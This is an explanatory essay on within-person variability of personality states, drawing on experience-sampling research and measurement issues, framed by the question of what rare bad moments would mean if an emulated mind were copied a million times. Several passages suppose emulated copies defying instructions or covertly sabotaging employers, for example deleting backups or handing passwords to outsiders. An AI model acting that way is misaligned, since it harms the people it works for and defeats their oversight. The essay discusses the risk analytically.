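# Within-person variability of behavior and the rare states of a mind copied millions of times

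## Why would one person's rare bad moments matter if the person were copied?

Within-person variability is the degree to which one person acts, thinks and feels differently from one moment to the next. Personality psychologists measure it by asking people several times a day, for days or weeks, what they are doing and feeling at that moment, and the answers vary widely. A careful accountant is sloppy some afternoons, and a mild one sometimes snaps at somebody. Something an accountant does once in twenty years matters little to most people, because there is only one copy of that accountant.

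In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what an economy would look like if software could cheaply reproduce individual human brains. The book's central idea is to train one such mind for a job and then "copy it a million times". An employer might carefully choose someone with a long, clean record, whom colleagues call dependable, and put a million copies to work. Even then, the employer might not have a million dependable workers, because on any given day some copy might be having the worst day of that person's life.

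### Traits, states and copies

A trait is a lasting difference between people, such as conscientiousness. A state is how a person acts, thinks or feels over a short period, rated on the same dimension as the trait, so a very conscientious person can spend an hour in an unconscientious state. Dependability is a trait, but an employer deals with a worker's states from hour to hour.

For decades psychologists argued over how much traits affect behavior. Some held that traits make people act much the same from one occasion to the next. Others held that behavior depends on the immediate situation, so that a person who is loud at a party may well go quiet in a seminar an hour later. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, argued that both sides were right about different things. Correlations between people's behavior in one situation and in another had come out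 no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same standing relative to everybody else. But when Fleeson averaged each person's behavior over a week and compared it with another week, the correlation was typically around 0.9. An employer can therefore expect a person's average behavior to be much the same next month, but that average is a poor guide to how the person will act in any single hour.

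An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Unlike a program that only imitates someone's output, it is meant to behave for the same reasons a real brain does, as the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it. The template is the scanned person, or the trained emulation, from which an employer makes the copies. A saved state is a stored record of an emulation at one instant, and any number of copies can start from it. In Hanson's scenario, each copy begins with the same memories and mental habits as the original, and its experiences diverge from there.

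### Five hundred careers in a week

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in a career. A million copies of that person, each working a 40-hour week, would together work 40 million hours a week, or 500 careers' worth. An act the person would commit about once in a career should therefore occur about 500 times a week among the copies, or about 100 times each working day.

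If a person would commit an act once in a career of about 2,000 weeks, each copy has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of committing it in a given week. Nobody would refuse to hire one person on those odds, but an employer running a million copies should expect about 500 such acts that week.

The general rule needs two quantities: p, the chance of the act in any one hour, and N, the number of hours. The expected number of events is N × p. The chance of getting through one hour without the act is 1 − p, and if the hours are independent of one another, the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

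1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a person has a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of doing a particular act. Over 40 million copy-hours, the expected number of events is 4, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. Over a single human career, the chance is only about 0.8%, so about 124 of every 125 people with exactly this disposition would retire without ever having done it. Their former bosses would not mention it in a reference, and they might not know about it themselves.

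| Chance per working hour | Expected events in one career | Expected events in one week of a million copies | Chance of at least one that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (once a year) | 40 | 20,000 | practically certain |
| 1 in 80,000 (once a career) | 1 | 500 | practically certain |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.008 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00008 | 0.04 | 4% |

Even the bottom row gives little comfort to an employer who keeps going. Fifty such weeks bring the expected number to two.

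The last column assumes that the copies act independently, but the expected counts do not. If the copies ran in perfect lockstep, with the same start, the same inputs and the same thoughts, they would amount to one worker repeated a million times, with 40 chances a week to go wrong instead of 40 million. For the act with odds of 1 in 10 million, the chance of any trouble in a given week would fall to 4 in a million, but when it happened, all million copies would commit the act in the same hour. The average would still be four events a week, but the employer would wait about 4,800 years for the first of them and then lose the entire workforce at once. Copies doing different tasks would fall somewhere between lockstep and independence. The closer they were to lockstep, the more the employer should prepare for a rare disaster rather than for frequent small incidents.

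The expected count assumes that the copies' hours resemble the person's own, and this assumption is the weak point of the argument. The figure p describes a life with weekends, bad nights, a mortgage and colleagues who would notice a bad moment. The copies in Hanson's scenario live quite differently, working perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. Copies that Hanson calls "spurs" do most of the work. They begin at the start of a workday and are retired or ended by its close, and many of their tasks take about an hour.

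This could make the true rate higher or lower. If the person would only ever have walked out in the third week of a bad run of sleep, a copy that starts rested every morning and stops every evening may never reach that state, and the right number of walkouts could be zero instead of 500. But a copy that expects to end at five o'clock faces a situation the template never did, so 80,000 hours of ordinary office life are weak evidence of what it would do. Hanson expects such copies to take their ending calmly, as a stretch of life that they choose not to remember. That may be right, but no such copies exist yet to test it.

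### Lapses and defiance

A bad moment can be either a lapse or an act of defiance. A lapse is a spell of careless or idle work by someone who is usually diligent. Defiance is deliberately refusing an instruction or working against it. Everybody lapses, but many people may go years without seriously defying an employer. Copying a person also has different consequences for lapses than for defiance.

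With lapses it is mostly the share of hours that counts, and copying leaves the share alone. Say, purely for illustration, that the person wastes 1 hour in every 100. A million copies then waste 400,000 hours a week, which sounds dreadful, but it is the same 1% that the employer would lose on the original. Anyone content to hire the person on those terms should be content with the copies. (There are jobs where one careless minute kills people, and there a lapse belongs with the more serious cases.)

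Defiance is different because the harm from a single act can be out of proportion to the time it takes. A copy that deletes the backups, or gives a password to an outsider, can undo the work of many others. The number of such acts therefore matters more than their share of the hours, and that number grows with every copy added. Going roughly by the figures above, four acts of defiance a week would do more harm than all the lapses together only if each destroyed more than 100,000 hours of work, somewhat over a full career. Many conceivable acts would do less harm than that. An open refusal might lose an hour of work and require a replacement copy, and if the instruction was a bad one, the refusal may even be useful. Covert sabotage by a copy with access to important systems could easily destroy more than 100,000 hours of work. So the simple argument is strongest for acts that are rare, deliberate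 and hard to reverse, which are also the acts we can learn least about from one person's working life.

### How far off is this?

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes the nearest attempt. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 GPUs (the chips that also run most AI). The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time and ran at 1/120th the speed of a real brain. Its wiring was largely guessed from an MRI scan a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and each neuron had five to ten times fewer connections than a real one.

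Emulation of smaller animals is further along, but still limited. A group at Berkeley built a model from the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons, and reproduced feeding and grooming. The group had to silence most of the virtual brain to do this, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate. Schons argues that a viable emulation must include hormones and other modulating systems, certain cells other than neurons, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model has all of these features, and tiredness, mood and grudges presumably depend on them. An emulated worker with small errors in these features might do the job perfectly well on an average day and still have a different set of bad days from the person it was copied from.

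Work published in the autumn of 2026 advanced the field but did not change this picture. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the count at over 166,000 neurons. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, whose findings appear in MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, identifies the bottleneck as experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* says that mapping every synapse of a human brain is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible today.

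A "digital twin" of a person may not reproduce that person's rare states. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced on 2 November, to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, collected over five years. The imaging tracks signals such as blood flow and does not record single neurons. A state that somebody enters once in 80,000 hours would almost certainly be missing from the recordings, and a model trained on them would be unlikely to reproduce it.

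Schons estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and they depend on first emulating an animal with under a million neurons. He allows that costs could be ten times higher and that a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, with no particular person's memories or personality. Emulating the dependable employee would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

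Running the copies would be a separate expense. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain on today's hardware would take about 20,000 GPUs, even with each neuron modeled in the simplest possible form, and that the simulation would run slowly because the chips spend most of their time moving data. A million copies would need 20 billion GPUs, many times more than the world has. If a GPU rents for two dollars an hour, one copy would cost $40,000 an hour, and running a million copies for a 40-hour week would cost $1.6 trillion. The hourly cost of a copy would have to fall by a factor of several hundred to match that of an expensive consultant.

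It is also unclear who would want an emulation. Hanson assumed that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived. AI is already well past that point, and emulation is still decades away by Schons's figures, so a business plan based on a million copied office workers looks much less likely than it did in 2016.

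## How much does one person's behavior vary from moment to moment?

Any estimate of what a million copies of a mind would do has to start with how much the original varies in an ordinary week. Psychologists know a good deal about this because they have been collecting reports of people's daily lives for almost fifty years.

### From a prompt to a distribution

Psychologists call their method of repeated daily questions experience sampling. *Experience Sampling Methods* (Conner, Tennen and colleagues, 2009) traces it to a 1977 article that proposed giving people pagers. Phones have since replaced the pagers. Studies typically ask for 1 to 10 reports a day over 3 to 30 days. For example, a person who answers five prompts a day for two weeks supplies 70 reports.

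The prompts usually come at times participants can't predict. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) texted people at a random time in each of five daily windows, the first from 8:05 to 9:50 a.m. Each survey closed after an hour, so participants couldn't easily save up the day's surveys and fill them in from memory at bedtime.

The participant then rates their own behavior, either at that moment or over the last half hour or hour. Gundogdu, Finnerty and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating the association between social interactions and personality states dynamics*, asked employees to rate, from 1 to 7, how "dependable, self-disciplined" and how "disorganized, careless" they had been during the last half hour. Researchers reverse the second rating, so that a 2 for carelessness becomes a 6, and average it with the first to get the person's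 state of conscientiousness for that half hour. Similar pairs of items measure the other four traits in the "Big Five", the standard set of broad personality traits: agreeableness, extraversion, emotional stability and openness (which some researchers call intellect).

After two weeks the researcher counts how often each person gave each rating. A fairly diligent person's 70 reports might look like this (the numbers are invented):

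| Conscientiousness rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 20 | 3 |

This person's average is 5.1. To find the within-person standard deviation, the researcher squares each report's distance from 5.1, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is about 0.9, which is roughly how far this person's behavior typically is from his or her own average. To find the between-person standard deviation, the researcher does the same calculation with each person's average in place of the reports and the group's average in place of 5.1.

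A table like this, which shows how often one person is at each level of a state, is called a density distribution. In 2001, Fleeson proposed in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* that psychologists treat the whole distribution as the person's trait, rather than the single number they had used before. A description of the worker above would then include the hour at level 2 as well as the score of 5.1 on conscientiousness.

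All of this relies on people rating themselves, and some of the spread must be error.

### Diligence and agreeableness at work

Conscientiousness and agreeableness are the two traits an employer of copies should care about most. Conscientiousness includes diligence. Agreeableness is the closest of the five traits to compliance, but the match is loose, since a warm and sympathetic person can still refuse an order.

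The study by Gundogdu and colleagues is especially useful because it took place at work. They followed 54 employees of a research center in northern Italy for six weeks, surveying them at 11:00, 14:00 and 17:00 on working days, and received 3,220 completed surveys. Reported conscientiousness averaged 5.53 out of 7 and agreeableness 5.13, and reports of both ranged from 1 to 7. The standard deviation across all reports was 0.99 for each trait, which reflects both differences between employees and how much each employee varied over time.

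The researchers also counted how often people moved between high and low reports from one survey to the next on the same day. A report was "high" if it was at or above the median for the whole sample and "low" if it was below. The last two rows follow from these counts.

| From one survey to the next | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then high | 893 | 986 | 753 |
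| High, then low | 373 | 328 | 422 |
| Low, then high | 322 | 300 | 392 |
| Low, then low | 290 | 264 | 311 |
| Chance of a low report after a high one | 29% | 25% | 36% |
| Chance of a low report after a low one | 47% | 47% | 44% |

An employee who reported high conscientiousness at 11:00 had a 29% chance of reporting low conscientiousness in the next survey, compared with 47% for an employee who started low. The earlier report therefore helps a little in predicting the later one, partly because some employees are consistently lower than others.

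Most of these moves were probably small. The median for conscientiousness was 5.5, so an employee who slid from 6 to 5 counts as having gone from high to low, though a boss might not notice the difference. The table is good evidence that diligence fluctuates within a working day, but much weaker evidence about idleness, let alone sabotage.

The distributions for conscientiousness and agreeableness are also lopsided. Skew is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative for one with a longer lower tail. It was −0.93 for conscientiousness and −0.86 for agreeableness, compared with 0.15 for extraversion. The scale probably accounts for some of this, because a person who averages 5.5 can go up by only 1.5 points but down by 4.5. Real diligence plausibly has a similar limit, since a very careful worker has much more room to get worse than to improve.

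Noftle and Fleeson (2010), in *Age Differences in Big Five Behavior Averages and Variabilities*, measured variation within each person separately from differences between people. They compared young (18 to 23), middle-aged (35 to 55) and older (65 to 81) adults. In two of their studies, participants reported their behavior several times a day for one or two weeks. In a third, participants did standardized activities in a laboratory on eight occasions. Average within-person standard deviations ranged from about half a point to well over one point on a 6-point scale.

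If a person's states follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the average. At the low end of that range of standard deviations, half a point, someone who averages 4 spends nearly all of the time between 3 and 5. At the high end, one point, someone with the same average ranges from 2 to 6, which is most of the 1-to-6 scale.

All three age groups varied a good deal, with young adults the most variable in agreeableness and emotional stability and older adults the most variable in openness. An employer worried about compliance might see the young adults' result as a small reason to copy someone past their early twenties. But the comparison is between different people at different ages, so it can't establish that any particular 20-year-old will become less variable.

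### Do people vary more than they differ?

A standard deviation of 0.9 is hard to judge without a comparison. Fleeson (2001) ran three experience-sampling studies, each covering two to three weeks of everyday life, and compared how much each person's behavior varied with several things, including the differences between people and the variability of emotion.

A typical participant's behavior generally varied more from moment to moment than average behavior varied between participants. This within-person variation was also close to the total variation in the data, so a few weeks of one person's behavior would show almost as wide a spread as moments picked at random from the whole group. Fleeson concluded that the typical individual "regularly and routinely manifested nearly all levels of all traits".

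Fleeson reported in a later review that, in the 2001 data, behavior on the five traits varied within a person just as much as emotion did. This is perhaps surprising, because people think of a trait like conscientiousness as more stable than happiness or distress. He also reported that he had since found large within-person variability in several other studies, using different methods.

Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable, Really?*, found something similar in two American students whom they prompted about twice an hour, up to 24 times a day, for about a week. On a scale from 1 to 100, the first student's trait ratings had an average standard deviation of 12.8, and his emotion ratings had one of 9.3. The second student's figures were 14.4 and 13.2. This is weak evidence that traits vary more than emotions, because the study had only two students and because each emotion score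 combined nine or ten adjectives while the trait scores drew on far fewer, and combining more adjectives smooths a score out. Still, neither student appears to have fixed traits and changeable moods.

The largest body of evidence from this line of work is a set of fifteen experience-sampling studies that William Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher pooled in 2009. According to Gori and colleagues' summary, behavior again varied more within participants than between them, and the typical individual routinely expressed "most levels of most states", a slightly more cautious claim than the "nearly all levels of all traits" of 2001. People varied especially widely in extraversion and conscientiousness, so their diligence fluctuated as well as their sociability.

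Later descriptions of this research differ. Conner and colleagues, who include Fleeson, say that behavior varied more within people than between them, while Gundogdu and colleagues describe the two amounts as almost the same. Fleeson's 2004 review uses "more" in one place and "at least as great" in another. Whether "more" or "about as much" is right depends on the study, and a single statistic makes the studies easier to compare.

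### The share of variation that lies between people

The intraclass correlation is the between-person variance divided by the total variance, where a variance is the square of a standard deviation:

intraclass correlation = between-person variance ÷ (between-person variance + within-person variance)

The intraclass correlation would be 1 if each person always behaved the same way, so that all the variation came from differences between people, and 0 if everyone had the same average, so that all the variation came from moment-to-moment changes within each person. At 0.5 the two sources contribute equally, so "people vary more than they differ" means an intraclass correlation below 0.5.

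Suppose the between-person standard deviation is 0.6 and the within-person standard deviation is 0.9. The variances are then 0.36 and 0.81, which add up to 1.17. The intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that is between people, is 0.36 ÷ 1.17, or 0.31. The standard deviation of all moments pooled across people is the square root of 1.17, about 1.08. The within-person standard deviation is 83% of this, so variation within one person can be close to the total variation even when people differ from each other.

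Suppose two workers from this group, Ana and Ben, average 5.1 and 4.5 on conscientiousness, a gap of one between-person standard deviation. If Ben is in the middle of the group, Ana is more conscientious than about 84% of it. If we compare a random moment from Ana's week with one from Ben's, the difference will average 0.6 in Ana's favor, but its standard deviation will be 0.9 × √2, or 1.27, because both of them vary. If the differences follow a bell curve, Ben will be the more conscientious of the two in about 32% of such comparisons, so a manager who observed each of them once could easily promote the wrong one.

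Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for Big Five states, and found mostly higher values in their own two studies. In the laboratory study, 186 students at German universities met in small groups on Zoom once a week for six weeks and rated themselves before and after each discussion. The daily-life study collected 72,211 reports from 1,596 German-speaking adults.

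| Data | Intraclass correlations | Within-person SD as a multiple of between-person SD |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work cited in 2026 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 2.1 to 1.4 |
| Laboratory study, Bauditz and colleagues | 0.29 (extraversion) to 0.56 (agreeableness) | 1.6 to 0.9 |
| Daily-life study, Bauditz and colleagues | 0.48 (extraversion) to 0.58 (agreeableness) | 1.04 to 0.85 |

In the earlier figures, people clearly varied more from moment to moment than they differed from one another. In the 2026 daily-life figures, the two kinds of variation were about equal, though for agreeableness people differed from one another somewhat more. The laboratory figures are borderline.

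The data on Italian office workers allow a rough check for conscientiousness and agreeableness, the two traits that matter most here. If the labels "high" and "low" reflect underlying ratings that follow a bell curve, the counts in the earlier table imply a correlation between one survey and the next of about 0.28 for conscientiousness and 0.35 for agreeableness. Some of that correlation probably reflects moods and tasks that carry over from 11:00 to 14:00, so differences between employees should account for an even smaller share of the variance. These data therefore suggest that both traits vary more within employees than between them.

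The newest and largest study may have come out so differently because of its mix of people. The intraclass correlation compares variation between people with variation within each person, so it changes when either does. If everyone's within-person standard deviation stays at 0.9 but a more varied group is recruited, so that the standard deviation of people's averages is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the intraclass correlation rises from 0.31 to 0.50 without anyone behaving differently. Online advertising may well have brought in a more varied group than one university's psychology students.

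The wording of the questions may also matter. Participants in the daily-life study placed themselves between two opposite adjectives, such as shy and sociable, according to how well each "describes me". That could lead people to report more on how they see themselves in general and less on what they had just been doing, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested on these data. The timing of the study doesn't explain the gap. The reports came in five waves about five months apart, so any slow drift in a person's behavior would have added to the within-person variation and lowered the intraclass correlation.

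The same arithmetic can mislead an employer. If a company hires only diligent people, its workers will differ little from one another in diligence, so the intraclass correlation will be low even though each worker is as changeable as before. In a workforce copied from one person, the between-person variance starts at zero by construction, so the within-person standard deviation is the number to look at.

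Which of the published figures is right matters less than one might expect. A worker like Ana, who is one between-person standard deviation more diligent than average, would spend about 12% of her moments below the average worker's level at an intraclass correlation of 0.58, 25% at 0.31, and 32% at 0.18. In all three cases, this would happen every day. But being less diligent than the average worker's usual level is far less extreme than walking out or deleting the backups, and these figures don't measure how often anybody does either.

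### Why a week is predictable and an hour is not

Fleeson's correlation of about 0.9 between weekly averages follows by simple arithmetic from the weak correlation between single states, even though the two look incompatible.

Say that single moments correlate at r = 0.3. In practice this means taking one random moment from each person, then another, and checking how well people keep their ranking. (In the simplest model this correlation is the same thing as the intraclass correlation.) The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation to expect between averages of k moments each:

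k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Five prompts a day for a week gives 35 moments. The result is then 35 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 34 × 0.3) = 10.5 ÷ 11.2, or about 0.94.

| Moments in each average | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 35 | 0.94 |

This is because good and bad moments cancel out. In the example with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 35 moments typically differs from the person's true level by only 0.9 ÷ √35, or about 0.15. That is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.6 between people's true levels, so the ranking hardly changes from one week to the next.

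The formula treats moments as independent apart from the person's stable level. In reality, a cold, a deadline or a row at home can affect many moments in the same week, so its effects would not average out as fully. This may partly explain why the observed correlations were typically closer to 0.9 than 0.94.

So a steady record over weeks is almost no evidence of steadiness from hour to hour. With the lowest intraclass correlation cited above, 0.18, the formula still gives a correlation of 0.88 between weekly averages. With the highest, 0.58, it gives 0.98. Someone whose colleague says "she's the same every week" may barely vary, or may behave very differently on Monday morning and Monday afternoon.

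Copying makes this worse, because the average of a large workforce hides the variation in its members. If a million copies each varied independently around the same level with a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their average conscientiousness would be only 0.9 ÷ 1,000, or about a thousandth of a point. A manager watching that average would see almost no change. But if the copies' states followed a bell curve, about 23,000 of them would be more than two standard deviations below their usual level at any moment.

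### Some people vary more than others

The within-person standard deviation given so far describes a typical person, but an employer would be copying one particular person, and people differ in how much their behavior varies. Fleeson tested whether these differences last by splitting each participant's reports into two halves and calculating the distribution for each half. People whose behavior varied widely in one half tended to vary widely in the other. The skew and kurtosis of their distributions were also stable. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from rare moments far from the average.

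Fleeson left open in 2004 whether it is good to be variable. Variability might be a sign of flexibility, a warning sign of incoherence, or neither. Gori and colleagues found in the fifteen pooled studies that people with higher emotional stability varied less in emotional stability, while people with higher intellect varied more in intellect. An employer who chose a calm and clever person to copy might therefore get steadier moods but less steady curiosity.

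Other researchers have found lasting differences in related behavior. Blanke et al. (2020), in *The Shape of Emotion Regulation*, sampled how 153 people managed their feelings, on about 70 occasions each, in two waves. Both the averages and the standard deviations were broadly stable within each wave and across the two. For emotions themselves, Shryock, Condon and Weston say in *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect* that it is unclear how much of a person's measured spread is lasting and how much is temporary, and how many reports are needed to measure it reliably.

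For roughly bell-shaped data, a standard deviation of 0.9 estimated from 70 independent reports has a margin of error of about 0.15. Two weeks of prompts could therefore distinguish a very steady candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, from an ordinary one at 0.9, but could not reliably distinguish 0.8 from 0.9.

Kurtosis would interest an employer more than the standard deviation does, because two workers with the same average and the same standard deviation can differ greatly in how bad their worst hours are. Imagine one worker who is always half a point above or below her average. Another is exactly at his average 96% of the time, and in the other 4% he is 2.5 points above or below it, equally often. Both have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only the second has really bad hours, and his kurtosis is 25 times hers.

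Kurtosis is also much harder to estimate for one person, because it depends heavily on the few most extreme reports. In the invented table of 70 reports near the start of this section, the kurtosis is 3.9, a little above the 3 of a bell curve. If the person's single answer of 2 had been a 1, the standard deviation would have risen only from 0.93 to 0.98, but the kurtosis would have jumped to about 6.

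## How much of the measured variability is real?

Nearly all the figures for variability come from people rating themselves on a phone in the middle of doing something else. If a careful worker taps 2 when she meant 5, the data will wrongly show that she was careless for half an hour. Such rating errors would not affect how copies of her behave, so an employer needs to know how much of the measured variability comes from the questionnaire.

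### Error in single ratings

A rating reflects the person's real state plus some error, such as a misread word or a hurried guess. If the errors are unrelated to the real states, their variances add:

measured within-person variance = real variance + error variance

Random error makes people look more changeable than they are. It has much less effect on the differences between people's averages, because errors mostly cancel over 35 or 70 reports. Error therefore biases the comparison toward finding that a person's behavior varies more over time than people's averages differ from one another.

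Reliability is the share of the measured variance that is real. Researchers can estimate it by asking about the same half hour in more than one way. Suppose that ratings of "dependable" and (reversed) "disorganized" have a within-person correlation of 0.54. For the average of the two ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.54 ÷ 1.54, or about 0.70.

In the earlier example, the within-person standard deviation was 0.90 and the variance 0.81. If 70% of that variance is reliable, the real variance is 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.567, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.75. Ana, who averages 0.6 points above the typical worker, would then spend 21% of her moments below that worker's usual level instead of 25%.

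If a person's behavior follows a bell curve, removing the measurement error lowers the share of moments at least two points below their own average from 1.3% to 0.4%. Error of this size would therefore more than triple the apparent number of very careless half hours, while adding only a fifth to the standard deviation.

This way of estimating reliability can overstate or understate how much of the variability is real. A passing mood that affects both answers counts as a real change in conscientiousness, while a half hour in which someone was dependable but untidy counts partly as error.

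### Does frequent asking change the answers?

Tired participants might start giving the same answer every time, which would shrink the measured spread. Frequent prompts could make people more aware of how they have changed since an hour ago, which would widen it. Podsakoff and colleagues' meta-analysis of employee studies found a larger within-person share of variance in studies that sent more prompts a day, but studies with different schedules also differ in other ways.

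In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021) randomly varied how often students answered questionnaires and how long the questionnaires were. In the first experiment, 313 students received either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those who received nine found the study more of a burden, but their mood and extraversion varied no more or less than those of the other group. In the second, 282 students answered either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire reduced the measured variability of mood but did not change that of extraversion.

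The random assignment makes this better evidence than the meta-analysis, at least for students over a week or two. Longer studies may be different. Hasselhorn and colleagues cite one in which depressed patients answered twice a day for five months, and their reported moods and thoughts varied less over time. Some of that decline may have been real change in the patients. Any decline caused by fatigue would have hidden real variability, whereas random error inflates the measured variability.

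### Ceilings and floors

The ends of a scale also limit how much anyone's ratings can vary. On a scale from 1 to 7, a person with average M varies most by answering only 1 or 7, which gives a standard deviation of √((M − 1)(7 − M)). This maximum is 3.0 for an average of 4 and 1.7 for an average of 6.5.

Hardly anyone answers like that, but the ceiling matters well before the limit. Suppose a worker's real conscientiousness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the worker marks 7 whenever the real level is 7 or higher. Ignoring rounding, a worker whose real average is 6 will show a standard deviation of 0.87. One whose real average is 7 will show 0.58. The most diligent candidates for copying may therefore look steadier than they are. (What a scale hides at its bottom end is a separate problem.)

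A ceiling effect could explain why emotionally stable people varied less in emotional stability in the fifteen pooled studies that Gori and colleagues summarize, but it doesn't easily explain why people with higher intellect varied more in intellect.

Researchers can statistically remove the part of each person's spread that the average predicts. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* (Anvari, Rensing and colleagues, 2023) reports that this adjustment makes the link between variability and poor well-being much weaker. The link had been fairly strong in studies using the raw standard deviation. The adjustment also greatly weakens the correlation between the spread of people's ratings and how variable they believe themselves to be. Anvari and colleagues checked this second result with 399 people over seven days and concluded that researchers can't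 use these two measures of variability interchangeably.

### People who favor the ends of the scale

On a seven-point scale, some people tend to mark 1 or 7, and others keep to 3, 4 and 5. Psychologists call these habits response styles. Because of them, two colleagues could have the same week but give ratings with very different standard deviations.

Baird (2006), in *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability*, found that people whose self-ratings varied more across roles or over time also gave more varied judgments of unrelated things. Baird, Lucas and Donnellan published a fuller version of this test in 2017. Participants rated their satisfaction with 25 neutral items, such as their telephone number, and rated four characters from *The Simpsons* on ten characteristics. Because everyone rated the same characters, the characters could not explain why some people's ratings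 were more spread out than others'. The spread of these ratings correlated with the spread of self-ratings, which suggested that both partly reflected habits in using scales.

Anvari and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people whose personalities vary more may really be more satisfied with some objects than others, and may really see larger differences between characters. The second idea is plausible. Carlson (2023) had two groups of more than 300 people rate either 30 or 90 others to study how people differ in how much their first impressions vary.

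Baird's group had anticipated this objection. They asked participants in the same city to rate the weather each day for the same two weeks. The spread of a person's weather ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.08 to 0.22, with the spread of their mood and personality ratings. The test was weaker than planned, though, because it hardly rained during the study.

The tests of response style also agree only weakly to moderately with each other. If ratings of cartoon characters and ratings of telephone numbers both measure a person's response style, someone whose ratings are widely spread on one test should also have widely spread ratings on the other. Across studies with samples of 93 to 203 people, the correlations between the spreads on the two tests ranged from 0.02 to 0.47.

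Anvari and colleagues therefore ran a new test with their 399 participants, who rated visual features of images as well as their own moods and personality. Only one of ten correlations between the spread of people's image ratings and the spread of their self-ratings was statistically significant. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance of getting at least one such result by luck.

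People's variability scores are stable over time, but that doesn't show that the variability is real, because a habit of marking the ends of scales could easily be just as stable. Baird cites correlations of roughly 0.70 between the same people's variability scores six to nine months apart. *Assessing meaningful within person variability in likert scale* describes a variability score, calculated from ordinary personality questionnaires, that correlated with the spread of people's responses in a diary study 20 months later.

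### Estimating each person's spread directly

The simplest way to measure someone's variability is to calculate a standard deviation from that person's reports and treat it as exact. A mixed-effects location-scale model instead estimates everyone's average (the "location") and everyone's spread (the "scale") together. One version has two parts:

rating = personal level + c × previous rating + remainder

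variance of the remainder = exp(a + b × x + u)

Here c measures how far one state carries over into the next, and a sets the typical spread. The term x is anything that might predict a person's spread, b is the strength of that effect, and u is whatever else makes this person more or less variable than others. The exponential function keeps the variance above zero. The model estimates everybody together, which pulls the estimated spread of a person with few reports toward the group's. This makes a candidate with a dozen odd answers less likely to look very unstable.

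Henninger, Vanhasbroeck and Tuerlinckx (2025), in *Affect dynamics or response bias?*, used such a model to measure the effect of extreme responding. Their data came from an experiment in which 1,398 people chose between doors on a screen 140 times. Each door revealed a win or loss of up to 50 pence, and participants then rated how they felt. The experimenters fixed the wins and losses in advance and gave everyone the same set, varying only the order. A separate questionnaire measured how strongly each person favored the ends of a scale.

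People who favored the ends of the response scale reported more variable feelings. For each unit of extreme responding, the standard deviation rose by about 4% to 7%. The paper gives this increase as 9% to 13%, but by its formula those figures are increases in the variance.

The paper calls the difference substantial, which seems too strong. Its estimates imply that extreme responding accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people in how much their ratings varied (measured as the logarithm of the variance). Once extreme responding is accounted for, someone one standard deviation above the middle in variability still had ratings that spread about 45% more widely than a typical person's.

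*Affect dynamics or response bias?* (Henninger, Menegola and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, looked at everyday emotions in ten existing datasets with 1,254 people. Each one-unit increase in extreme responding was associated with a 12.8% larger standard deviation. Participants' average scores for extreme responding ran from about −0.7 to 1.0, so the most extreme responders would show a spread about 23% larger than the most restrained. Response style can therefore explain only a small part of the differences between people, since some had standard deviations around 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and others had standard deviations above 0.3, about six times as large.

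These results are compatible with Anvari and colleagues' study, which found almost no effect. The experiment implies a correlation of about 0.1 or less between extreme responding and variability, and a study of 399 people would fail to detect a correlation that small at least half the time.

Response style is also less of a problem when comparing the differences between people with the differences between moments. Someone who exaggerates every answer also exaggerates their average, so the habit can inflate both. It is a bigger problem for an employer comparing two candidates, because the one who looks steadier may just avoid the ends of the scale.

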